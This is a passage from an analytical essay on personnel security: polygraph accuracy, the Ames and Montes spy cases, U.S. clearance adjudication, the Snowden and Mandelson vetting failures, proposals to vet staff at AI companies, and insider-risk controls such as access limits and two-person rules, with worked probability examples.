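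The council's main reply was that these benefits depend on people believing that the machine works. It found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to an inert machine that they think is real, which psychologists call a "bogus pipeline". An agency could therefore obtain admissions with a test that had no accuracy, as long as employees didn't find out, so admissions are not evidence that the polygraph is accurate. The committee expected the benefits to shrink in the long run as more people learned how weak the evidence for its accuracy is.

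The profession's own reviews also defend the test's accuracy, estimating an average of 89% for tests about known events and 85% for screening, with a plausible range for screening of 77 to 93%. Some pooled research also finds that tests work better when examinees have more at stake, which supports the practitioners' complaint about laboratory studies.

If the 85% figure is right and applies equally to spies and loyal employees, the test would catch eight or nine of the ten spies in the council's example of 10,000 employees, but would also fail about 1,500 loyal people. About 1 in 180 of those who failed would be a spy, or about 1 in 76 if the figure were 93%. Even if an agency accepted all the profession's claims about accuracy, it would have no reason to treat a failed screening test as proof that an employee is a spy.

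Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research published since 2003. They concluded that its quality had changed little and that the council's conclusions still stood. They also said that supporters had misrepresented the council's analysis by claiming it backed an accuracy of 90% or more. In their view, the technique does better than chance, but its error rate is unknown. Their review covers criminal cases, where the test should work best, so it does not support using the test for screening.

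### Ames and Montes

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and betrayed many of the agency's Soviet sources, several of whom were executed. He passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 report on the case. Investigators later matched his lunches with a Soviet diplomat to large deposits in his bank account, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. *Trump & Co's Polygraph Pandemonium* (2025) reports that when Senator Dennis DeConcini visited Ames in jail and asked how he had passed, Ames said the tests "don't work."

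Ana Montes analysed Cuban affairs for the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for Cuba from 1985 until her arrest in September 2001. She passed a polygraph test in 1994. According to the FBI, a colleague reported suspicions about her in 1996. A security official interviewed her, but she admitted nothing, and he filed the matter away. He thought of her again four years later, when he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington. Montes spied out of conviction and took almost no money, so a search of her finances like the one that exposed Ames would have found little.

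Two famous failures don't show how often polygraphs miss spies, because people hear about a spy who passed only when something else exposes them. Polygraphs have also helped to catch spies. Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, did badly on routine tests in late 1995, which contributed to the investigation that led to his arrest the next year.

The two cases fit the council's calculations. On its lenient setting, a spy has an 80% chance of passing one test and, if the results are independent, a 64% chance of passing two, so Ames's results would have been ordinary. On the more sensitive setting, he would have had only a 4% chance of passing twice, but hundreds of loyal colleagues would have failed as well. The council also thought Hanssen would probably have gone undetected for years even if the FBI had tested him three times.

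### Testing the Joint Staff

Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) reported that the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department were using polygraphs to find people who talk to journalists. The Pentagon's tests that year reached as high as the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to Salon (2025), which cited The Washington Post, the tests stopped after a senior adviser complained to the White House that he had been unfairly targeted.

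In August 2026 investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, the 1,500 to 2,000 officers and civilians who help the country's top military leaders plan operations. Swan, Entous and Haberman reported in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that the investigators were looking for the source of stories about the war with Iran, which had left the United States short of important munitions. The investigators asked people whether they had disclosed classified information to the press or passed on information about the depleted stocks. NDTV Profit's *Iran War Leaker Hunt* quotes Donald Guter, a retired rear admiral, as saying he had never seen polygraphs used "this broadly or at this seniority level". People familiar with the investigation thought it was also meant to discourage others from talking to reporters.

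These tests were closer to a criminal investigation than to routine screening, because the investigators knew a leak had occurred and could ask about its subject. The base rate was also probably much higher than for espionage. Suppose one of the 50 was the source and the test was as good as the council's optimistic one. On the sensitive setting, it would have had an 80% chance of flagging the leaker but would also have flagged about eight innocent people. On the lenient setting, it would probably have flagged no innocent people, but the leaker would have had an 80% chance of passing.

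Those figures are better than the ones for catching spies, but hardly good enough to justify ending an officer's career. If the leak came from somewhere else, such as another part of the Pentagon, everyone who failed was innocent. Officers who knew their superiors suspected them might also have reacted strongly even when telling the truth.

### Eye-tracking and automated scoring

The Pentagon has been looking for better instruments, including EyeDetect, made by the Utah company Converus. It uses infrared cameras to track a person's pupils and eye movements while she answers questions on a screen, then gives her a credibility score. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* reports that testing at the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2022 gave mixed results. The government then had Oak Ridge National Laboratory write its own algorithm,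 and Congress added $3 million. As of 2025, no directive authorised agencies to use such scores in clearance decisions.

*Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* compared the two instruments on concealed information tests and found no significant difference in accuracy. The researchers discarded five polygraph recordings because of poor data but no eye-tracking recordings, so eye-tracking may be more practical. But the sample was small, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy, and the researchers called the work preliminary. Even if eye-tracking matches the polygraph's accuracy, it would have the same difficulty when few of the people screened are offenders.

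The other line of work uses artificial intelligence. Current budget documents put $31 million towards a project that includes AI algorithms to score polygraph charts, decision aids for examiners, and thermal cameras that detect changes in blood flow. Slides from 2021 to 2025 also describe tools to judge people's emotions and truthfulness from their voices, faces and words. On 5 October 2026 Military Times reported that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for clearances, had said in a statement the previous Wednesday that its current research did not include generative AI, large language models, facial and micro-expression analysis, or vocal analysis. The agency did not mention the models in its slides that look for patterns of "deceptive speech" in what people say and write, and it declined to explain why it had excluded the voice and face tools.

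Leaving out facial and vocal cues makes sense, since decades of research have found no reliable sign of lying in them. Scoring polygraph charts by software is a more modest idea and is more likely to help, because a program scores the same chart the same way every time. But it can't find information about lying that the chart doesn't contain.

The software's accuracy also depends on its training data. A Pentagon official said in July that the models had trained mainly on laboratory studies with volunteers, the kind of evidence the council thought overstated accuracy. Examiners' verdicts on real employees would be no better as training data. As *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* argues, a second examiner who reviews a chart can only agree or disagree with the first, and neither knows whether the person lied. Software trained on those verdicts would learn to copy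 examiners, including their mistakes.

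## Security clearance investigations and decisions

The U.S. government usually decides whether to trust someone with a security clearance by reading a file of what the person has written about themselves, what official records show, and what people who know them have told an investigator. Most Americans who hold a clearance have never taken a polygraph test.

Suppose the aircraft-parts company wins a contract on a secret programme and its database administrator now needs a Top Secret clearance. She cannot apply on her own, so the company sponsors her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, puts together a file on her background. An official called an adjudicator then reads the file and grants or refuses the clearance.

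### Building the file

The administrator starts with Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. She lists her homes and jobs over the past ten years, her relatives, her close foreign contacts and her trips abroad. She also answers questions about arrests, drugs, unpaid debts and some mental health conditions. Knowingly lying on the form is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Investigators can check most of her answers against outside records, unlike the answers about attitudes and undetected thefts on an integrity test.

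The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that most people take three to ten days to fill in the application form. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency finds errors in 5% of forms, while the US Agency for International Development found them in 50%. The two agencies probably check the forms differently, since one agency's applicants are unlikely to be ten times as careless as the other's.

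Investigators compare the applicant's answers with police, court, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, an investigator also interviews her and talks to colleagues, neighbours and friends. The investigator asks them who else knows her, and so finds people she did not choose. An employer who phones the referees on a CV rarely reaches such people.

### The thirteen guidelines

Since 2017 all federal agencies have used the same published criteria, Security Executive Agent Directive 4. Each of its thirteen guidelines lists facts that count against an applicant and facts that can outweigh them. The table gives one example of each.

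| Guideline | Counts against the applicant | Can outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Supporting a group that wants to overthrow the government by force | Leaving the group on learning its aims |
| B. Foreign influence | A close relative through whom a foreign state could apply pressure | The relative's position makes pressure unlikely |
| C. Foreign preference | Hiding a foreign passport | Foreign citizenship that comes only from birth or parents |
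| D. Sexual behaviour | Conduct that exposes the person to blackmail | The conduct can no longer be used for blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Deliberately leaving facts off the questionnaire | Correcting the omission before anyone raises it |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts | Illness or job loss caused them, and the person acted responsibly |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drink-driving | Treatment and a record of abstinence |
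| H. Drug involvement | Illegal drug use | The use was long ago and is unlikely to recur |
| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that may impair judgement | Treatment that controls it |
| J. Criminal conduct | Evidence of a crime, even without a charge | Time and signs of rehabilitation |
| K. Handling protected information | Taking classified files home | Poor training caused the breach |
| L. Outside activities | Working for a foreign government | Giving up the work when told of the conflict |
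| M. Use of information technology | Entering a computer system without permission | The misuse was minor and meant to get work done |

No fact on either list settles a case automatically. The adjudicator considers the "whole person", including how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the applicant was at the time, why she did it, and whether it could recur or expose her to pressure. The guidelines give no points or weights, so the adjudicator has to judge how much each consideration matters, unlike an interviewer with a good scoring scale that describes each score. If doubt remains, the directive requires the adjudicator to refuse clearance.

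### Debts and a brother abroad

Suppose the administrator was born abroad and became an American citizen in 2011. Her husband lost his job in 2023, and the couple fell behind on their bills. She owes $34,000, and two lenders have passed her debts to collection agencies. In January 2026 she agreed to repay $600 a month, and she has made every payment since. Her mother, a retired teacher, still lives in the administrator's birth country, and the administrator sends her $200 a month. Her brother works there as an engineer for a state-owned aircraft maker. The administrator reported all of this on the form.

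| Fact | Against her | For her |
|---|---|---|
| $34,000 of debt | She could be tempted by money, and she did not pay as agreed | Her husband's job loss caused it |
| Repayment plan | It will take almost five years | She began it herself and has kept to it |
| Mother abroad | Close contact, and a parent whom officials could threaten | The mother has no government role |
| Brother abroad | He works for a state that would want the company's drawings | She reported him, and her husband, home and career are in the United States |

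The debts alone would probably not prevent her from getting the clearance, because they came from something outside her control and she was repaying them before an investigator asked. Her brother is a bigger problem. The adjudicator has to consider whether she might one day have to choose between his safety and the drawings, and cannot tell that from her past conduct. If her brother had an ordinary job, such as dentistry, she would probably get the clearance. As things are, two careful adjudicators could reach different decisions. An agency can also grant a clearance with conditions, such as regular proof of her repayments.

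Her position would be much worse if she had left the two debts in collection off the form. The investigator would have found them in her credit report, and the adjudicator would have had to decide whether she forgot them or lied. A lie would make her other answers less credible too, including those about her brother.

If the adjudicator intends to deny her a clearance, the government must give her its reasons in writing. As a contractor's employee, she can respond and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where she has to persuade the judge that the facts in her favour outweigh those against her. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have rarely questioned these decisions since.

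### From conduct to reliability

The file has one advantage over the methods in the earlier sections. It covers ten years of typical behaviour, most of it from times when the administrator didn't expect anyone to look. She can prepare for an interview, but she can't change the record of a bill she paid late in 2023.

An adjudicator uses facts about an applicant's conduct, vulnerabilities and ties to infer how the applicant will handle classified files, and each step is uncertain. Someone who fails to pay bills may still keep secrets, and the more plausible worry about debt is that a foreign intelligence service could offer to pay it. Even so, money trouble, like a failed polygraph test, doesn't show that a particular applicant is likely to become a spy, because spies are so rare. Suppose that 1 applicant in 1,000 is a future spy, and that half of future spies have money trouble when they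 apply, compared with a fifth of other applicants. An applicant with money trouble would then have about a 1 in 400 chance of being a future spy. Nobody knows the true figures, but serious debt would have to be very rare among loyal applicants before it could identify a spy.

### When cleared Americans turned to espionage

The Defense Department set up its Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after the FBI caught John Walker, a Navy officer who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for about 17 years. Its researchers have used court records, news reports and other public sources to build a database of Americans caught in espionage. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covers 209 of them.

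Few of the spies PERSEREC studied had joined the government in order to spy. Most turned to it later, often after something in their lives had changed. About a quarter had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and approached the Soviets in 1985, when a divorce and his new partner's spending had left him in debt. A check made when he joined would have assessed him under different circumstances.

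Spies' motives have changed too. Money was the most common motive during the Cold War. Herbig's 2008 edition, which covered 173 people, found that 80% of those who began after 1990 received no payment. They were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens or to have relatives or other ties abroad, and to act from divided loyalties. About two-thirds had volunteered. These findings give some support to the guideline on foreign influence, but foreign ties are a weak predictor of whether an individual applicant will spy, because millions of Americans have relatives abroad and almost none of them spy.

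British evidence on timing is similar. In 2013 the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government body, published a study of more than 120 cases of harm by insiders. Only 6% of the insiders had joined their organisation intending to abuse their access. If that figure held everywhere, a perfect test of intentions at hiring would prevent about one case in sixteen.

That calculation understates the value of vetting because everyone in the study had passed whatever checks their employer made, so it leaves out people whom the checks stopped or deterred from applying. A check before hiring may also turn away people whose debts, drinking or resentments would have made them easy to recruit as spies ten years later. Agencies still need an initial check because some applicants are already working for another country. Ana Montes, an analyst who spied for Cuba, had agreed to do so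 before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, and its check missed this. For most cases, though, the research supports checking people again after hiring, which agencies used to do every five or ten years and now do largely through automated record checks.

### Delays, refusals and automation

Agencies refuse clearance to few applicants. In the early 2010s, intelligence agencies reported refusal rates to Congress ranging from well under 1% to several per cent. These rates leave out people who withdrew when they saw the clearance form, or whose employer dropped them after an awkward interview.

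Delay affects far more people. Czyz's GAO testimony, *Personnel Vetting* (2026), reports that as of early 2025 agencies took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret cases, against a goal of 114. Times had lengthened since 2022. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025 contractors' employees waited 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 days for a Secret clearance.

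According to the government's quarterly report, *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, the clearance agency's backlog had by then fallen by 56% since January 2025, to about 117,000 cases, and the investigation stage of Top Secret cases had become 50 days shorter. But ClearanceJobs reports that adjudication, the next stage, was taking longer, so some of the delay had moved there.

Long waits also weaken security, because agencies let people start work before their checks are finished. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim Top Secret access for White House staff for up to six months. *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, by a former CIA official in Homeland Security Newswire, recounts an MS Now report that Natalie Harp, one of Trump's closest aides, worked at the White House for more than a year while declining several times to begin the normal clearance process.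 She has since submitted the forms and received a clearance.

The government hopes software will shorten the queue. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes an official on using AI "to make these little tiny decisions" and then passing the result to a human. "Hours" can hardly describe the whole process, which still took more than seven months in the latest published figures. Czyz describes a further plan to adjudicate low-risk cases automatically, so that adjudicators have more time for difficult ones. This is sensible, since most applicants have little in their files to weigh. But it would not help catch a spy like Montes, whose case could easily count as low-risk because she took almost no money and had an excellent work record.

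These plans depend on a new computer system that is behind schedule. The Defense Department began it in 2016, after hackers had stolen vetting files on more than 22 million people, and expected to finish in 2019. It now aims for late 2027. By 2024 it had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones it is to replace. The theft also showed that vetting itself creates a risk, because the files record the debts, affairs and foreign relatives of people with access to secrets, which a foreign intelligence service could use to find recruits.

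### Why no agency can state its accuracy

An agency cannot calculate how accurate its clearance decisions are, because it never learns how the people it refuses would have behaved, and among those it clears, it learns only about the ones who are caught. PERSEREC's 209 espionage cases over 69 years average about three a year, and some of those people never held a clearance, while about four million Americans held one in 2015. If an agency refuses 2,000 of 100,000 applicants, and ten of the 100,000 are future spies, its refusal rate is 2% whether it stops all ten or none.

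Agencies could still measure how well they do the work by giving the same file to two adjudicators to see whether they agree, or by counting how many files lack a required interview. In 2009, GAO estimated that 87% of about 3,500 investigative reports for new Top Secret clearances at the Defense Department lacked at least one required document, most often proof of employment.

More recent oversight has concentrated on speed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the process across the government, told GAO that it uses its data to judge progress only on timeliness. The office's overall goal, to establish and maintain a trusted workforce, is too broad to compare with any result. GAO also checked 305 timeliness statistics from seven agencies and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete.

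One mistake caused much of the trouble with the timing data. The clearance agency was supposed to exclude the slowest tenth of cases and calculate every average from the rest. Instead it excluded the slowest tenth separately at each stage, so a case that got stuck at one stage dropped out of the average for that stage. The General Services Administration's paperwork stage appeared to take 28 days when it took 36. The agency corrected the method from late 2024, so part of the apparent slowdown since 2022 could come from the correction.

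GAO recommended that the Director's office make agencies follow guidance on reliable data. According to GAO, the office answered that it lacks traditional enforcement powers and relies on cooperation. The office cannot make agencies count days correctly, so it is unlikely to get them to measure the quality of their judgements, which is harder.

### Edward Snowden's reinvestigation

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency who had previously worked for the CIA, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents about American surveillance. USIS, a private company that carried out many of the government's background checks, had reinvestigated him in 2011 so that he could keep his clearance.

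In August 2013, The Wall Street Journal reported that a government review had found the background investigation of Edward Snowden incomplete. The investigators had not verified his account of an earlier security violation or of his time at the CIA, and they had not properly looked into a trip to India that he had failed to report. They had also learned little from anyone who knew him other than his mother and his girlfriend.

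In 2014 the Justice Department alleged that USIS had passed at least 665,000 investigations to the government as complete between 2008 and 2012 without the quality review its contract required. These made up about 40% of the company's work in that period. The government said the company did this to increase revenue. In 2015 the company's parent settled by giving up at least $30 million in payments it said the government owed it. The allegation concerned the company's general practice and does not establish that anyone skipped the review of Snowden's file.

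Nobody can say whether Snowden would have lost his clearance after a thorough investigation. Applicants can often satisfactorily explain an undeclared trip or an old violation. His supporters regard him as a whistleblower who acted on principle, and an investigator in 2011 might have found no sign of what he would do two years later. He told the South China Morning Post that he took his last job, with the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, to gain access to evidence of the agency's hacking. By then he intended to take documents, but he already held a clearance, and agencies generally accept one another's clearances without a new investigation.

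### Peter Mandelson's vetting

Snowden's investigators failed to collect facts, but an institution can also collect them and go ahead despite a warning. In December 2024 the British government announced that Peter Mandelson, a former cabinet minister, would be its ambassador in Washington. The Cabinet Office had already reported to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, on what was publicly known about him. According to *In Westminster, all eyes are on Olly Robbins* (Rea, 2026), the report covered Mandelson's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, his business links with Russia and China, and his past resignations from the cabinet.

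UK Security Vetting, the central government service, investigated Mandelson after his appointment was announced. He was being considered for developed vetting, the clearance that almost everyone in the Foreign Office needs. On 28 January 2025 the service sent the Foreign Office a summary of about ten pages, with a level of concern and a recommendation. The government later confirmed that the Foreign Office had granted clearance against the service's advice. Mandelson took up the post in February, and Starmer dismissed him that September when newly released emails showed how close he had been to Epstein.

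Ministers said for months that Mandelson had passed his vetting. The recommendation became public on 16 April 2026, after a Guardian investigation. Starmer sacked Olly Robbins, the Foreign Office's most senior official, that night. Four days later, Starmer told Parliament that he had been wrong to appoint Mandelson (Hansard, 2026).

Robbins gave his account the next day, in evidence recorded in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He rejected the word "overrule", because UK Security Vetting advises the Foreign Office and the Foreign Office decides. He said he had never seen the summary. His security director had told him on 29 January that the case was borderline, that UK Security Vetting was leaning towards refusal, and that the department could manage the risks. He had also heard that those risks did not concern Epstein. He said the prime minister's office called constantly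 to ask when the clearance would arrive and never asked whether it would. He maintained that his staff had nevertheless done the vetting to the normal standard.

Catherine Little, the senior official at the Cabinet Office, largely supported Robbins on the rules when she appeared before the Foreign Affairs Committee two days later, and she thought due process had been followed. The Foreign Office is one of a few departments for which the vetters' recommendation is not binding, an arrangement that dates from the centralisation of vetting after 2017. Robbins had heard that the Cabinet Office thought vetting might be unnecessary because Mandelson sat in the House of Lords, but the emails Little had seen showed a Cabinet Office security official advising that it should go ahead. She had also found an email that recorded the decision and some measures to limit the risks, but not the risks themselves.

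Paul's *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog* reports that in May 2026 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called it unacceptable to overrule security advice "to suit some other objective". The committee also complained that the government was withholding the vetting file. In July the Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the usual checks had not been made, called the record-keeping appalling, and found no evidence of what the safeguards were. It wanted the government to stop announcing appointments before clearance has been granted. Starmer denied that his office had applied pressure, according to The Straits Times' *Mandelson appointment as US envoy ‘disastrous’ for Britain*.

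The officials have a good case on who had the power to decide, but the committee has the better case on the order of events. The King had already approved the appointment, Washington had accepted it and the prime minister had announced it, so a refusal would have embarrassed all three. The official who had to decide never read the ten-page document and only heard a spoken account of it. Mandelson's later disgrace doesn't prove that the vetters were right. He lost the job over Epstein, and if Robbins's briefing was accurate, the vetters' concerns were about something else, though nobody outside government knows what.

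The government has since released three volumes of papers, but much remains unknown. A Conservative MP asked in August whether Mandelson's clearance had come with restrictions or follow-up checks, but in September a minister would not say, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026). In October the government agreed that departments should take part in background research on political appointees, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Mandelson report* (2026). It put off answering the recommendations on vetting until Adrian Fulford reports on the independent review he is leading.

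The third volume, the Cabinet Office's *Return to an Address of the Honourable the House of Commons* (2026), appeared on 26 November. That day Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the papers showed that officials were well aware of the risks from Mandelson's business interests. In the committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026), she asks which meetings he had to stay out of and what information officials kept from him. She also asks why he could hold unrecorded meetings with Palantir, a client of Global Counsel, the advisory firm in which he still had a stake. Fulford's report was still unpublished.

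### Vetting staff at AI companies

In 2026, several groups proposed that companies developing advanced AI should vet their staff in a similar way. The groups fear that an employee could steal a model, sabotage research or use an unreleased system to cause harm, perhaps on behalf of a foreign state.

The most detailed scheme is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Staff at the lowest level get basic checks. At the top two, investigators interview employees and their referees and verify what they say. The company also monitors these employees more closely and can restrict what they do after leaving. The standard presents this as the closest a private company could feasibly get to a government clearance. It also says that companies may need the government's help, through classified contracts, shared information or a new law, to be secure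 enough against the attackers the standard is meant to address.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, propose adapting government background checks and clearances to people with access to sensitive AI systems, but accept that some parts would not transfer. The experts they consulted did not rank vetting among their top ten priorities. One obstacle is that the government ordinarily clears only citizens, while AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. A private employer that rejected people for having foreign relatives could also face a discrimination claim, and companies can't search intelligence files for an applicant's name.

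Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give vetting a smaller role. They want companies to report on the means, motive and opportunity an insider would need to do harm. Vetting and records of security violations bear on motive, while limits on access bear on opportunity. Companies would send this part of the report to regulators in confidence, because a public description of the safeguards could help a malicious employee get round them. They do not expect vetting to settle the question of motive, and they warn that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from insiders.

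## Limiting the harm a trusted person can do

The aircraft-parts company has hired its database administrator, and the government has cleared her. Nobody knows what she will want in five years, so the drawings need protection that works even if the company and the government have misjudged her. Martin and Mercer sort protective measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures, such as vetting, come before an organisation gives somebody access. In-trust measures, such as monitoring and aftercare, apply once the person has access. Foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, support both.

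Safeguards for people already in trusted positions matter because most known harmful insiders turned harmful only after they joined. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) similarly discussed monitoring laboratory staff because people in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had already passed their screening.

Employers also learn little from a clean record. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own organisations in 143 countries. Of the offenders, 88% had never faced a fraud charge and 4% had a fraud conviction. Employers had run background checks on 64% of them before hiring, and 88% of those checks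 turned up nothing worrying. The other 12%, about one case in thirteen overall, turned up a warning sign, and the employer hired the person anyway.

Employers are partly responsible for these clean records, because an offender who leaves without being reported to the police can pass the next employer's check. They referred only 54% of the cases to the police, and 35% of the employers that didn't refer a case gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

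### Limiting what one person can reach

Under the "need to know" principle, people can see only the information their work requires. For example, a company's database administrator has to keep the engineering database running, but she doesn't need to read the drawings stored in it. The company could encrypt the drawings and give the key to somebody else, so that she can back up and restore the files but can't open them.

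The expected loss from betrayal is the chance that an employee betrays the company multiplied by the value of what she could take. If the company cuts the number of drawings she can read from 10,000 to 500, and all are equally valuable, the expected loss falls by 95%, whatever the chance of betrayal. A questionnaire that halved that chance would be remarkable, but it would cut the expected loss by only 50%. Access limits also help if a criminal steals her password or she deletes the wrong files by mistake.

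These limits tend to weaken over time. Employees change roles and keep their old access rights, which Martin and Mercer call privilege creep, and people who become insiders often gain even more access. The fraud data fit this pattern. The median loss was $50,000 when the offender had worked there for less than a year and $200,000 when they had worked there for more than ten years. But long-serving staff also tend to be more senior, and frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to accumulated access and how much to rank.

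The company should therefore review everybody's access regularly and remove what they no longer use. Tight limits can also cause delays. If the database fails at three in the morning and the person with access is asleep, the factory may have to stop. The company could allow emergency access that leaves a record, as long as somebody reads the record the next day.

### Requiring a second person

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. In an accounts department, for example, the person who enters an invoice cannot approve the payment. A two-person rule requires two people to take part in a single act. A company could let an administrator prepare an export of drawings but have a security officer release it.

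The benefit depends on how likely the second person is to go along:

chance that both betray = chance that the first would × chance that the second would, given that the first would

Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 would betray the company. If two people choose independently, the chance that both would betray it is 1 in 1,000,000. If the second person would go along with the first 1 time in 10, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

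| Chance that the second person goes along | Chance that both betray |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

Colleagues' decisions to commit fraud are unlikely to be independent. Two colleagues may share a grievance or a friendship, and one can persuade, pay or threaten the other. If the decisions were independent, nearly every fraud would have a single offender, but 49% of ACFE's cases involved two or more. The 49% doesn't measure how often a colleague would go along, because the cases include organisations where one person could have acted alone. Still, accomplices are common enough to make the 1 in 1,000,000 figure useless for planning. Some accomplices were outsiders, mainly suppliers, whom a rule about two employees would not cover.

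Carelessness can weaken the rule more than dishonesty can. Suppose the security officer knowingly approves a harmful request 1 time in 10, and otherwise approves half of requests without reading them. A harmful request would then get through 55% of the time, and the overall figure would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,800.

The rule also works better if a would-be thief cannot choose her partner. If she could approach ten colleagues, each with a 1 in 10 chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is 65%. But colleagues who refuse may report her. If half of them do, each approach has a 10% chance of success and a 45% chance of exposure, so her chance of finding a partner before somebody reports her is 10/(10 + 45), or about 18%. Two-person rules and reporting by colleagues therefore strengthen each other.

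Suppose a colleague who earns $100,000 a year spends five hours a week checking a database administrator's work. Over ten years that costs about $125,000. If the checks lower the chance of betrayal in that time from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, preventing betrayal justifies the expense only if a betrayal would cost more than about $139 million. Few companies own a database that valuable. But the colleague can also catch mistakes, which are much more common. If the administrator has a 1 in 10 chance of making a $2 million mistake in those ten years, and the colleague would spot it, preventing it is worth $200,000 on average, which is more than the checks cost.

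### Gathering evidence over time

Many employers start new staff on probation, a trial period in which they can dismiss people more easily. Probation gives an employer months of evidence about ordinary work instead of an hour's interview. But people on probation know they are being judged, so their behaviour may not be typical, and probation ends too soon to catch most fraud. Only 10% of the offenders in ACFE's cases had been with the organisation for less than a year.

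Continuous vetting keeps checking people after they have been given access. Computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for their names, and an official looks into anything that turns up. *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), describes an early example at American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The government renewed each scientist's approval every five years, but the FBI also received an automatic notice if police arrested and fingerprinted an approved scientist, and it had begun checking names against its databases about every six months. If a problem is equally likely to arise at any time, checking every six months instead of every five years cuts the average delay in finding it from two and a half years to three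 months.

Faster searches only help with problems that are on record. Resentment, sudden wealth and odd behaviour at work usually aren't, and colleagues are most likely to notice them. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, while internal audit, the next most common method, uncovered 15%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the rest came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources.

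ACFE recommends training staff to recognise fraud. In its data, trained employees were only about 1.2 times as likely as untrained ones to report a fraud, though ACFE concludes that they were more than twice as likely. Among employees who reported a fraud, 71% worked for organisations that provided training and 29% for organisations that did not. But 67% of all the organisations in the study provided training, so the first figure would have been close to 67% even if training made no difference.

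Colleagues can also suspect the wrong people. ACFE found that 84% of offenders had shown at least one warning sign, most often living beyond their means (39%) or having financial difficulties (29%). It did not collect the same information about honest employees, many of whom are also short of money or going through a divorce. If 30% of honest staff showed at least one sign and 1 employee in 100 were committing fraud, only about 1 in 36 employees with a warning sign would be an offender. Such signs could justify a discreet check of the accounts or an offer of help, but not an accusation.

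### The warnings about Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, for posting classified documents online, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Air Force's inspector general concluded that he alone was responsible for the leaks, but that members of his unit had "enabled" them by not properly supervising his access. According to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*, members of the unit responded inadequately to at least four security incidents. His supervisors did not know he was posting classified material. The Air National Guard took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty.

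Colleagues in the unit had seen him looking at intelligence that his job did not require, which is evidence that a clearance investigation rarely obtains. The inspector general found that a few of them understood enough to report him but chose not to pass on the full details, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. Their fear is understandable, since a report can end a young colleague's career. An organisation that wants people to speak up early therefore needs mild responses, such as temporarily limiting somebody's access while it asks questions, as well as severe ones.

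Teixeira's case also shows how a well-meant practice can weaken an organisation's access limits. His unit's leaders had encouraged technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. According to the inspector general, this made it less clear who needed to know what, so a colleague who saw a technician reading intelligence had less reason to find it strange.

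Supervisors may be a weak point in many organisations. In ACFE's data, people who reported a fraud directly to somebody, rather than through a hotline, most often went to their immediate supervisor (32%). If that supervisor does nothing, the warning may go no further, so employers need a second route, such as a security office or an anonymous web form.

### Changing what betrayal is worth

An employer can also try to make betrayal a bad bargain. Suppose a foreign buyer offers the administrator $200,000 for the drawings, which she would keep whether or not anyone caught her. If she cares only about money, she will refuse when

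chance of being caught × what she would lose if caught > $200,000

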